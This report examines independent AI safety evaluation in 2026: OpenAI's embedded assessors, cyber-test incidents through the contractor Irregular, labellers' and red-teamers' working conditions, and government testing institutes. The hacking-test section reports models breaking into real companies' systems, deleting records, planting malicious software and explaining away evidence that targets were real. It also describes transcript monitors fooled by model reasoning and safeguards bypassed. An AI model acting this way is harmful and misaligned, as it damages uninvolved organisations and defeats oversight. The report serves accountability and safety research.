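Goodfire's role is the least like an outside check. The company specializes in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. thezvi thought this looked much like contract work. He also relayed a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI's researchers will still be the main audience for its findings. Goodfire's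 work may well make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public much reason to trust them.

### What Apollo may repeat

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are clearly better than those in the 2025 contract excerpts, which required approval for any publication and did not bar OpenAI from refusing it simply because a finding was unfavourable.

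The rules on conversations are stricter. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak with. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It cannot publish information from employees unless Apollo can establish it independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

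Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week during training. Apollo can report this if the logs record it. If nobody kept the logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, readers would learn only that it had declined to confirm something.

One reason for such a rule is that the engineer may be mistaken or may know about only one of several monitors. Another is that an attestation commits the company in a way that a casual remark does not, so a false one would be more serious and easier to hold against OpenAI later.

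But the rule gives the least protection to information that nobody wrote down, which is what makes interviews worthwhile. It may also expose the source. To request an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard, and because only a short list of people are allowed to talk, OpenAI may be able to guess who said it. Six weeks after the dismissals, that risk could discourage even employees on the approved list from talking.

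### Whether this is employee-like access

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She compared their position to that of an employee who has no Slack and can discuss company information only with approved coworkers. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can in many cases also approve each member of an assessor's team. A developer with that power could keep out a researcher who had been difficult before.

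The dismissed researchers were harsher. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He said he had asked colleagues why these talks were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

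OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

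Her description may be accurate, because an outsider who can inspect unreleased models and training data has far more access than most evaluators had in 2025. But under the terms announced in November, OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise of access like an employee's, because employees do not need permission to talk to one another. The lack of an industry standard does not explain why OpenAI chose a list, since Anthropic had encouraged its staff a month earlier to share information with METR much as they would with colleagues.

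The narrower agreements do help investigators focus. A team that can look anywhere may take on too much, whereas Apollo has six people and four months to check four stated claims. If it concludes that one of the claims is false, OpenAI will find it hard to dismiss the result as an outsider's misunderstanding. Nathan Calvin, another critic quoted by thezvi, accepted the collaborations as reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

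But none of the four assessments covers what thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job, checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The warning lost in May was a failure in those practices, and an assessor confined to models and training data could miss the next one. Transluce's second assessment may come closest, because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results inform release decisions. So far, this is only an intention the two organisations share.

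## Hacking tests run by a contractor

OpenAI's four assessors mostly study models and records that stay inside the company. Security contractors do riskier work, because they let a model attack computer networks. A developer wants to know before release whether its model could help a criminal hack a bank, and the most direct way to find out is to have the model attempt a similar attack. The contractor builds a network for a made-up company and hides a piece of secret text, the "flag", on one of its machines. The model succeeds if it finds the flag. Security experts train with the same exercise, which they call capture the flag.

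Developers also build such networks themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company also hires partners because they offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone and assess its models independently.

Good tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, wanted to build one around serious, unpublished software flaws. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, he says one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. According to Canal, a frontier developer dismissed this and said its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

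Developers usually switch off some safeguards for these tests, because they want to know what the model can do, not whether a filter would stop it. Protecting outside systems then depends on keeping the model inside the test network. Someone has to seal the network, watch the run, stop it if the model gets out, and warn the owner of any real system it enters. When a developer and a contractor share a test, each may assume the other is doing this.

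### The incidents at Irregular

Irregular is an Israeli security company that has tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that testing before a release takes at least thousands of simulations, and that the company typically has 48 to 72 hours for a set of tests.

Anthropic discovered the problem with these tests, and it looked only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. On 23 July 2026, two days after that disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, it had found three incidents across six runs. In each incident, Claude was working in or with an Irregular test network that should have been offline, and it got into an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest incident dated from April.

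Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

The most serious harm came from Claude Opus 4.7, which reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic added in September that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used what it took from that system to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

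On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, a break-in in January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The AI agent that Anthropic used for its July search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting material for METR's outside investigation, which led them to the break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

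The other three developers learned of their incidents at about the same time but disclosed them at very different speeds. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular told all four developers in late July that the problem was a single issue.

| Developer | How it found out | When it told the public | Where it placed the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
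| Anthropic | Its own search, 23–24 July | 30 July; fourth incident on 9 September | A misunderstanding with Irregular; later also its models' behaviour |
| OpenAI | Notice from Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | A fault in the test environment |
| Meta | Notice from Irregular, late July | 5 August | A fault by Irregular |
| Google | Notice from Irregular, late July | 18 September | The test, not its model |

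Google confirmed its incidents only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google said that it had made sure the companies knew and that they had suffered no damage. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google detected the incidents in July, but it is unclear whether Google found them itself or learned of them from Irregular.

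Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Google saw no need to tell the public because Gemini's safety mechanisms had ultimately stopped the model. Anthropic's experience makes this a poor reason for silence. Its internal research model also stopped by itself, but when Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking. Anthropic concluded that the stop may have been lucky. Google's evidence is somewhat better, since Gemini stopped three times rather than once, but by then it had already entered all three companies' systems.

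### How each company assigned responsibility

Meta blamed its contractor, Irregular, most directly. Its spokesperson said in a CNN report quoted by Willison (2026) that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given the model internet access. Irregular responded that this was the "exact same" issue Anthropic had already disclosed, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

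OpenAI (2026) also traced the cause to the test environment. But in the same announcement it promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and notification, which suggests that the old arrangements left some of these unclear. OpenAI made this promise partly in response to a second set of incidents, at the UK AI Security Institute.

Anthropic accepted part of the blame, saying that either side could have checked every route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs as the tests ran, or read more of the transcripts. It also examined its own instructions. Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access and had never told it which systems were off limits. The company said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

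Irregular said its engineers had invented a company for one scenario and failed to notice that the name matched a real web domain. Because the test network was connected to the internet, a few models targeted the real site. At a conference on 3 November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure and said that Irregular had not set up the isolation as intended, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Bloomberg noted that he had disclosed few technical details, and that his 11,000-word post in August hadn't supplied them either.

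Part of Irregular's account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. Irregular says the issue came from a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its first three incidents happened in three different scenarios, and the matching name explains only one of them. All three involved the open connection, so checking the connection would have prevented them all, while checking invented names more carefully would have prevented only one.

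Lahav also called the fix "very straightforward" and said it took a day. But the first known incident happened in January, so it took about half a year for anyone to see that something needed fixing. Irregular says in its defence that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that the log of a hacking test is full of attacks anyway. Anthropic first counted six such runs in 141,006, an even lower rate. This fairly explains why a person reading the logs would miss a real attack, but it is a weaker excuse for not noticing that a machine that should have been offline was connecting to the internet.

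Anthropic revised its account in September. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. The company now regrets making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It found that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. When staff edited the transcript to make the danger clearer to Mythos 5, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

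Anthropic also found a possible cause in how it trained Mythos 5. It had trained two versions, one with extra exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task. It released the version without these exercises, partly because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake, and thinks this probably made Mythos 5 less aligned than its more recent models.

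The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to one problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than to four model failures. That explains how the models got out, but not everything they did afterwards. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, a difference Irregular had no control over.

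### Who would have to pay

In their accounts of the incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI did not say what their contracts with Irregular required. If Irregular promised a sealed network, it broke the promise and may owe its customers compensation. But the owner of a hacked website is not a party to those contracts, so they do not limit whom the owner can sue.

The owner would have arguments against both Irregular and the developer. Irregular left the connection open. The developer supplied a model without its usual safeguards and, at least in Anthropic's case, gave it false information and no boundaries. The owner's lawyer would also consider who could pay. Bloomberg reports that Irregular raised $80 million in a funding round, far less than its customers have, so the developer is the obvious target. A developer that lost could try to recover the money from Irregular, but even with a promise to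 cover damages, it would get only what Irregular could pay.

Irregular says the real site lacked several common security practices, which made it easy for most frontier models to break into. The poor security might reduce any damages a court awards the owner, but the owner never agreed to take part in a test.

There may be no one to prosecute for what the models did, although Bloomberg describes some of it as "potentially illegal acts". A model cannot be prosecuted, and the main American hacking statute covers people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, but Irregular and its customers meant to attack a company that didn't exist. Insurance may not pay either, because a commentator in Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* doubts that many cyber policies were written with such an event in mind.

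Most of the public blame went to the developers. Reuters named Meta in its headline and Xinhua named Google, and even in November Bloomberg's headline identified Irregular only as a firm tied to OpenAI and Anthropic. Politicians did not accept the contractor's involvement as an excuse. In an August letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations with testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure.

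A contract may make Irregular bear the loss, but anyone who sued would probably sue the developer, and the press blamed the developer regardless of the contract. This isn't bad for safety, because a developer that expects to be blamed publicly has a strong reason to inspect its contractor's network. Irregular also has reason to be careful, since one mistake could lose it four of the most important customers in its business.

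### New rules and METR's investigation

Irregular disabled the affected test and paused its evaluations of OpenAI's models. It says it will recheck invented names before each run, have people read more of the logs, and work with the customer to document each test's setup. It is also preparing a white paper on how to run such tests safely.

Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It has also built monitors that halt a run when a model probes the boundaries of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The monitors reliably caught this behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

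Another of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts afterwards, did much worse. It would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the figure rose to about 50%. More monitoring by Irregular might therefore also have failed if the monitor had relied on the model's account of its actions.

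Anthropic's agreement with METR, which it announced on 9 September, covers all four incidents. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks. Both sides must agree to an extension, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. In July Anthropic had also said METR would be able to run the models involved, which METR could not do with the main model in the Hugging Face inquiry.

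These terms have an important gap, because Anthropic mentions its own transcripts and employees but not Irregular's engineers or records. METR should be able to find out why Claude attacked real companies, but it may have to take Irregular's word for why the connection was open, which Irregular is investigating itself.

METR also runs its own evaluations, so it could have had the kind of accident it is judging. It did an initial scan of its tests and found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone (METR, 2026).

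METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early November, eight weeks after the announcement. The Indian Express notes that METR's 5 November report on the speed of Anthropic's research was separate from this investigation. Until METR publishes its findings, the most detailed account of what Claude did comes from Anthropic, which trained it.

### Independence and the risk to bystanders

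Hiring Irregular made developers' hacking tests somewhat more independent. A developer that designs its own test may unintentionally leave out the scenario its model would handle worst, and a contractor that also works for other customers brings different ideas.

By the end of July, Irregular knew that models from four developers had attacked real systems, but it waited to publish its report until its customers had commented publicly, "out of respect for their respective processes". A few days' delay can be justified while the victims secure their systems, but the public waited seven weeks to learn that Google was one of the four, and learned it from a newspaper. If Irregular had been free and willing to publish, it could have said in the first week how many developers were affected.

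The time pressure Lahav complained of may also come partly from the customers. Some testers told Axios that they used to get weeks with a model and now get days. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that because the companies give access voluntarily, outside testers "have to stay on their good side", and he sees the short deadlines as a consequence. A contractor in that position will find it hard to say that the network isn't ready and the release has to wait.

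One company's error exposed four developers, which could not have happened if each had used a different contractor. But sharing a contractor may also have gotten a warning to OpenAI much sooner than using separate ones would have. Anthropic told Irregular on a Monday, and Irregular told OpenAI on the Wednesday.

Doing the tests in-house would not have removed the danger either, since OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from one of OpenAI's own tests. Both cases harmed organisations that had no part in the testing. Outsourcing also divided knowledge of the test setup between two companies. Anthropic knew it had told Claude there was no internet access, Irregular was responsible for a network that had it, and for half a year neither company compared the instructions with the network. A simple precaution would be to try to reach an outside address from inside the network before every run and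 send the developer the result.

That check works only when the network is supposed to be sealed. Lahav and the UK AI Security Institute both argue that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers have that access and a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. They may well be right, but someone then has to decide in advance which real systems the model may touch, usually without the owners' knowledge.

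## Workers who label and provoke harmful content

Labelling or provoking harmful content mostly hurts the people who do it, whereas a hacking test that goes wrong can damage a stranger's website. Labellers read or watch violent, sexual and hateful material and sort it into categories, while red-teamers try to make a model produce such material.

Unlike labellers, who receive harmful material from someone else, red-teamers have to help create it. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this "interactional labor". The red-teamer plays a malicious user, imagines the harm that user could do, records what the model wrote, and starts again. For example, a red-teamer testing whether a model will write racist propaganda may first have to learn how white supremacists talk.

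### From a label to a filter

ChatGPT's predecessor, GPT-3, sometimes made violent, sexist or racist remarks because it had learned from hundreds of billions of words from the internet. Hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean that text by hand, according to Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME magazine. OpenAI therefore built a second AI system to detect such text, in roughly these steps:

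1. OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to a contractor, whose workers marked them as, for instance, sexual abuse, hate speech or violence.
2. Engineers trained a detector on the marked passages. The detector guessed a category for each one, and the training adjusted it until its guesses mostly agreed with the workers'.
3. The detector could then judge text that nobody had read. Inside ChatGPT, it checked answers and filtered out toxic ones before they reached the user.
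4. Engineers could also use it to remove toxic text from the training data of later models.

The filter learns from the labellers' judgments, including their guesses. In March 2022 one worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story she was labelling counted as sexual violence. The story began with a rape and later described the victim as responding. The documents contain no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

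### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

The contractor was Sama, a San Francisco firm that employs labellers in Kenya, Uganda and India and markets itself as an "ethical AI" company. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers in Kenya worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. The companies disputed parts of what he found.

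| | Workers and documents | Sama | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 | Said it set no targets |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 | Said Sama managed pay |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time | Had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling |

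A worker who reads 250 passages a shift has about two minutes for each, and some passages ran to more than 1,000 words. At Sama's figure of 70, the worker has nearly eight minutes for each. The workers' claim that they had no time for counselling is therefore more plausible if the higher figure is right.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also covered its offices, benefits, team leaders and quality checks. The most junior labellers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour, slightly more than these labellers took home after tax.

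All four workers said the job had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic description of sexual abuse. Four people are a small part of the workforce, and unhappy workers may be easier for a journalist to reach, so the interviews cannot show how common such harm was. The evidence on pay is stronger because it includes payslips.

OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health. It said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that their exposure to harmful content would be limited. OpenAI did not mention in this statement whether it had checked the conditions.

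In February 2022 Sama began a separate trial for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images. It delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50, and a billing document listed some under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had asked for images in illegal categories only after the trial began. Sama's East African staff raised concerns with executives, and the company cancelled all its work for OpenAI eight months early. OpenAI called the request for illegal images a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them.

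Four employees said their managers told them the OpenAI work was ending for another reason, because TIME had published an exposé of Sama's moderation work for Facebook on 14 February. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the OpenAI work would wind down. It may have ended for both reasons.

Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. When Sama told them that it no longer wanted to expose them to such material, they answered that the work supported their families.

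### How companies buy this work now

Sama gave up content moderation and language work in 2023 but continued to label data for Meta. The Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reports that Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in April 2026 after Meta ended a major contract. Two months earlier, a Swedish newspaper had reported that Meta's smart glasses captured intimate footage. A Sama worker told Arends (2026), in *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, that the company then searched for whoever had leaked the information. Meta said it had dropped Sama for failing to meet its standards.

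Arends also cites SOMO, a Dutch research group, which counted almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. Some intermediaries, such as Sama, have employees, while others, such as Scale AI's Outlier platform, pay independent contractors by the task. A contract may also pass through subsidiaries in several countries, so a worker with a complaint may not know which company to approach.

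Developers now also recruit lawyers, programmers and people with doctorates through brokers such as Mercor. The pay can be far better. Vermes reports in *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People* that one recruit accepted work at $55 an hour, but her project ended after two weeks. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that Mercor doesn't tell its recruits whose AI they are training, and that it faces three class actions over its use of independent contractors. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor at another broker says that the client cut the time allowed for each task, and that she went unpaid if she ran over. She asked for a false name because her contract had confidentiality clauses.

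Most of these tasks teach models professional skills and involve nothing gruesome. The same terms would be more dangerous for someone who labels descriptions of abuse, because time limits discourage breaks and a freelancer usually has no employer to pay for therapy. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on American data workers, lists the lack of mental health protections among its complaints.

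Surveillance is another complaint. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe over Outlier's monitoring and identity checks. Scale AI answered that it discloses these practices and that contributors agree to them. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that no regulator has found wrongdoing.

The most important lawsuit over who is responsible for psychological harm is in Nairobi. More than 180 former Facebook moderators accuse Meta and its contractors Sama and Majorel of forced labour, unfair dismissal and intentionally harming their mental health, and are seeking $1.6 billion. Meta argues that Sama handled their employment, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators*. Despite that headline, the court had only ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination, and the case was still going on in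 October 2026.

In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could face proceedings in the country over moderators it had hired through contractors, as Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) reports. The moderators reviewed social media posts, not training data, but an AI developer that hires labellers through a Kenyan contractor should expect the same challenge.

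Workers have also begun to organise. In May 2023, 150 African AI workers voted to do so, according to TIME, including Richard Mathenge, who labelled text for OpenAI at Sama. Kenya now also has a Data Labelers Association, and *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes its campaign. The association's president, Joan Kinyua, told Arends that she would have good pay and protection from the harms of the job if she worked directly for Meta.

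### What the work does to people

In 2024 there was almost no research on red-teamers. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024), a workshop proposal with co-authors from OpenAI and Microsoft, names few if any studies of the practice and says non-disclosure agreements hide much of it. It also notes that red-teamers include permanent staff, contracted experts, volunteers and crowd workers, whose risks and protections probably differ a great deal.

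*When Testing AI Tests Us* has no new sample either. It argues by analogy, partly from a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Participants gave electric shocks to a virtual learner when she answered wrongly. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, though weaker ones when they could only read her text. Red-teamers may therefore suffer even though they know they are talking to a machine.

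Pendse and colleagues borrow protections from four professions:

- Actors step out of a role after a performance and talk about how it felt. Red-teamers could do the same, and use a separate computer profile for testing.
- Therapists burn out less when their cases vary, so managers could rotate red-teamers between subjects.
- War photographers treat disturbing images like radiation, limiting the dose and watching for warning signs such as heavier drinking.
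- Content moderators get help from colleagues who know the job. Companies could pay experienced red-teamers to provide such support, and keep counselling confidential and separate from the employer.

These ideas are sensible, but the paper does not test them on red-teamers. One study it cites should also make companies cautious about relying on counselling. In that study, moderators were less distressed where mental health services were available and where they talked to colleagues, but those who used the services were not significantly better off.

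The best direct evidence comes from Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*. In summer 2023 they surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. They later tested their recommendations in workshops with 14 people. Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did red-teaming.

Some interviewees described moral injury, the guilt or shame that can follow when people act against their own values. People could feel worse about themselves the better they were at making a model misbehave. One interviewee had immersed themselves in white supremacist blogs to learn the language.

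The survey figures are less alarming than the interviews. On average, respondents rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. People who worked longer without a break tended to sleep worse, but the correlation was moderate (0.43) and does not prove that the work was the cause. Red-teamers typically spent 15 hours a week on harmful content, while most respondents overall spent 30 to 40. All 67 respondents had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it.

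The researchers recruited mainly through technology companies and their suppliers, and over three-quarters of respondents were full-time employees. Sama's labellers also had jobs with benefits, but a freelancer paid by the task might be in a quite different position. Zhang and colleagues recommend that employers warn applicants about the material, let workers adjust tools that blur or mute it, and stop measuring productivity only by hours or volume. The last change is directly relevant to the Sama workers' complaint that productivity demands left little time for counselling.

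Some evidence favours the companies. OpenAI's guidance on outside red-teaming recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent, and red-teamers in an early Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. Pendse and colleagues cite both examples, but think other testers have had worse experiences.

*I've Seen Enough* (2025) measured moderators' mental health with established scales and, in its American sample, diagnostic interviews by trained assessors. Nobody appears to have studied red-teamers this carefully, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes psychological research on them as still limited. It studies red-teamers from stereotyped groups, who may recognise insults that others miss but also have to read insults about themselves all day.

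### What automation has taken over

Software now does much of the repetitive work. Programs can write attack prompts in bulk and grade the answers, so a developer can cover far more topics than human testers could. Even a prepared list of prompts can help, and one red-teamer in the *AURA* interviews found it reassuring that somebody else had thought of the prompts.

People still do much of the rest. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in and around red-teaming in China. Of the 15 red-teamers, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. Tools have improved since then, but *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists more than 20 studies that used human testers, including several from 2026 and one with at least 1,000 people.

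Automation may also make the remaining human work worse. Pendse and colleagues expect tools to handle the kinds of content common in their training data, which would leave people with the strangest and most disturbing cases. A red-teamer might then see fewer passages a day but hardly any harmless ones. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) also compares red-teaming with content moderation. It argues that tools should support human judgment instead of replacing it, partly because red-teaming has no standard measure of success.

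### Whether the cost falls fairly

Critics argue that a safety effort loses moral standing if its burdens fall on people with little pay, credit or voice. Kauna Malgwi, a former Sama worker, said after the 2026 layoffs that technology companies keep the power while the risk passes down to the least protected workers. LiFO's *Εταιρεία στην Κένυα που συνεργάζεται με τη Meta απολύει πάνω από 1.000* relayed her remarks from the *Guardian*. Showing that the filter works does not answer this objection, because it concerns moral legitimacy.

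The companies usually reply that the contractor is the employer. That is true, but the developer decides what material needs labels and how much it will pay for them. Meta says it requires contractors to pay above the local industry standard and to provide trained support on site, but this helps only if someone checks that they comply.

Sama says it offered unlimited mental health support and paid four times the local minimum wage. The pay claim appears inconsistent with payslips from the OpenAI project, but Kenya has no single minimum wage, and Sama may have meant a different rate or period.

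The need for this work does not justify the conditions, although many people want it and the Sama labellers objected when it ended. Doubling the take-home pay of a junior labeller on $1.44 an hour would have added about 12% to OpenAI's hourly bill before tax, or roughly $25,000 over the whole project. A year later, OpenAI was reportedly in talks that valued it at $29 billion. The workers' consent also counts for less if they did not know what they were agreeing to, and several people in the *AURA* interviews had expected a much easier job.

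Nonprofit evaluators are in a very different position from data labellers. METR is well funded and can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions. OpenAI names METR and Apollo Research in its announcements, but in 2023 it did not disclose which companies labelled its data. Some of this difference is reasonable, because labellers are hired to supply data, not to judge whether a model is safe to release.

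Red-teamers' job is to find faults, but many lack an evaluator's freedom to report them. One outsourced red-teamer told Ren and colleagues that managers had angrily ordered his team to stop its attacks because they wanted the defenders to win.

Labellers can also have information that is useful to evaluators. They know when the instructions are unclear or the pace forces them to guess, and Sama's East African staff objected to the request for illegal images. The interviews METR has described were with developers' own employees. If evaluators also interviewed labellers, in private and with protection from their employer, labellers would gain some of the say they lack, and evaluators might find faults in a filter that its developer has missed.

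## Government institutes as testers

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, so neither loses a client or a donor by reporting that a model is dangerous. But they need developers' permission to test unreleased models, and they work for governments with their own hopes for the AI industry.

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that governments must understand AI better to regulate it well, and gives the institute the job of collecting the evidence. The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, began under President Biden. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, first as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and in 2026 as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for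 Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Access by agreement

Both institutes get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls the company's agreements with both institutes "voluntary", and AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI the same way. AISI also signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI.

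AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes how the institute tests whether a model could help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, whether it can manipulate people, how well it works without supervision, and how easily an attacker could get past its safeguards. Time before a release is short, so AISI starts with automated tests that take a few days. If these show a worrying jump in ability, its staff spend a week or two testing the model by hand. The most thorough stage can take several more weeks and may include experiments comparing people who have the model's help with people who don't. AISI also tests models after release, since a new tool or a change in training can give an old model new abilities.

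The work of the American centre, CAISI, with OpenAI shows how a developer can benefit. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. In July 2025 it found two flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take over the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless. It then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI itself and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws and described them publicly that September.

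AISI used to publish much less than it found. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that it had tested 22 models and got past the safeguards of every one, but had not named them and had published only two detailed evaluations. Customers therefore couldn't tell whose safeguards were weakest. In 2026 AISI published separate reports on named models, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

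The public may not see a government institute's findings until after a model is released. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release but published its findings on 1 December 2026, about two weeks after the model came out. OpenAI responded that it had released the model with stricter safeguards than the version AISI tested.

### What a state can add

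Governments know things about attackers that they can't tell METR or Accenture. AISI argues that government testers can use this information to judge threats to national security. For example, an intelligence agency may know which step in making a weapon has stopped a particular group, and a government tester can then check whether a model helps with that step.

AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, uses a simulated company network. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the network's design, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. When AISI published the results, the NCSC told British organisations to reassess their defences. METR can publish warnings, but it can't issue official national guidance.

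A public body should also be easier to hold to account, because elected politicians can question it and change its budget. But public funding is not always generous. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In August, METR announced funding commitments of seven times that amount.

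### Why AISI does not certify models

In *Early lessons*, AISI wrote that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify with confidence that a system is safe. If a model carries out an attack in a test, that proves it has the ability, but a failure may mean only that the tester stopped too early or left out a useful tool. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats demonstrated abilities as a lower bound on what a model can do.

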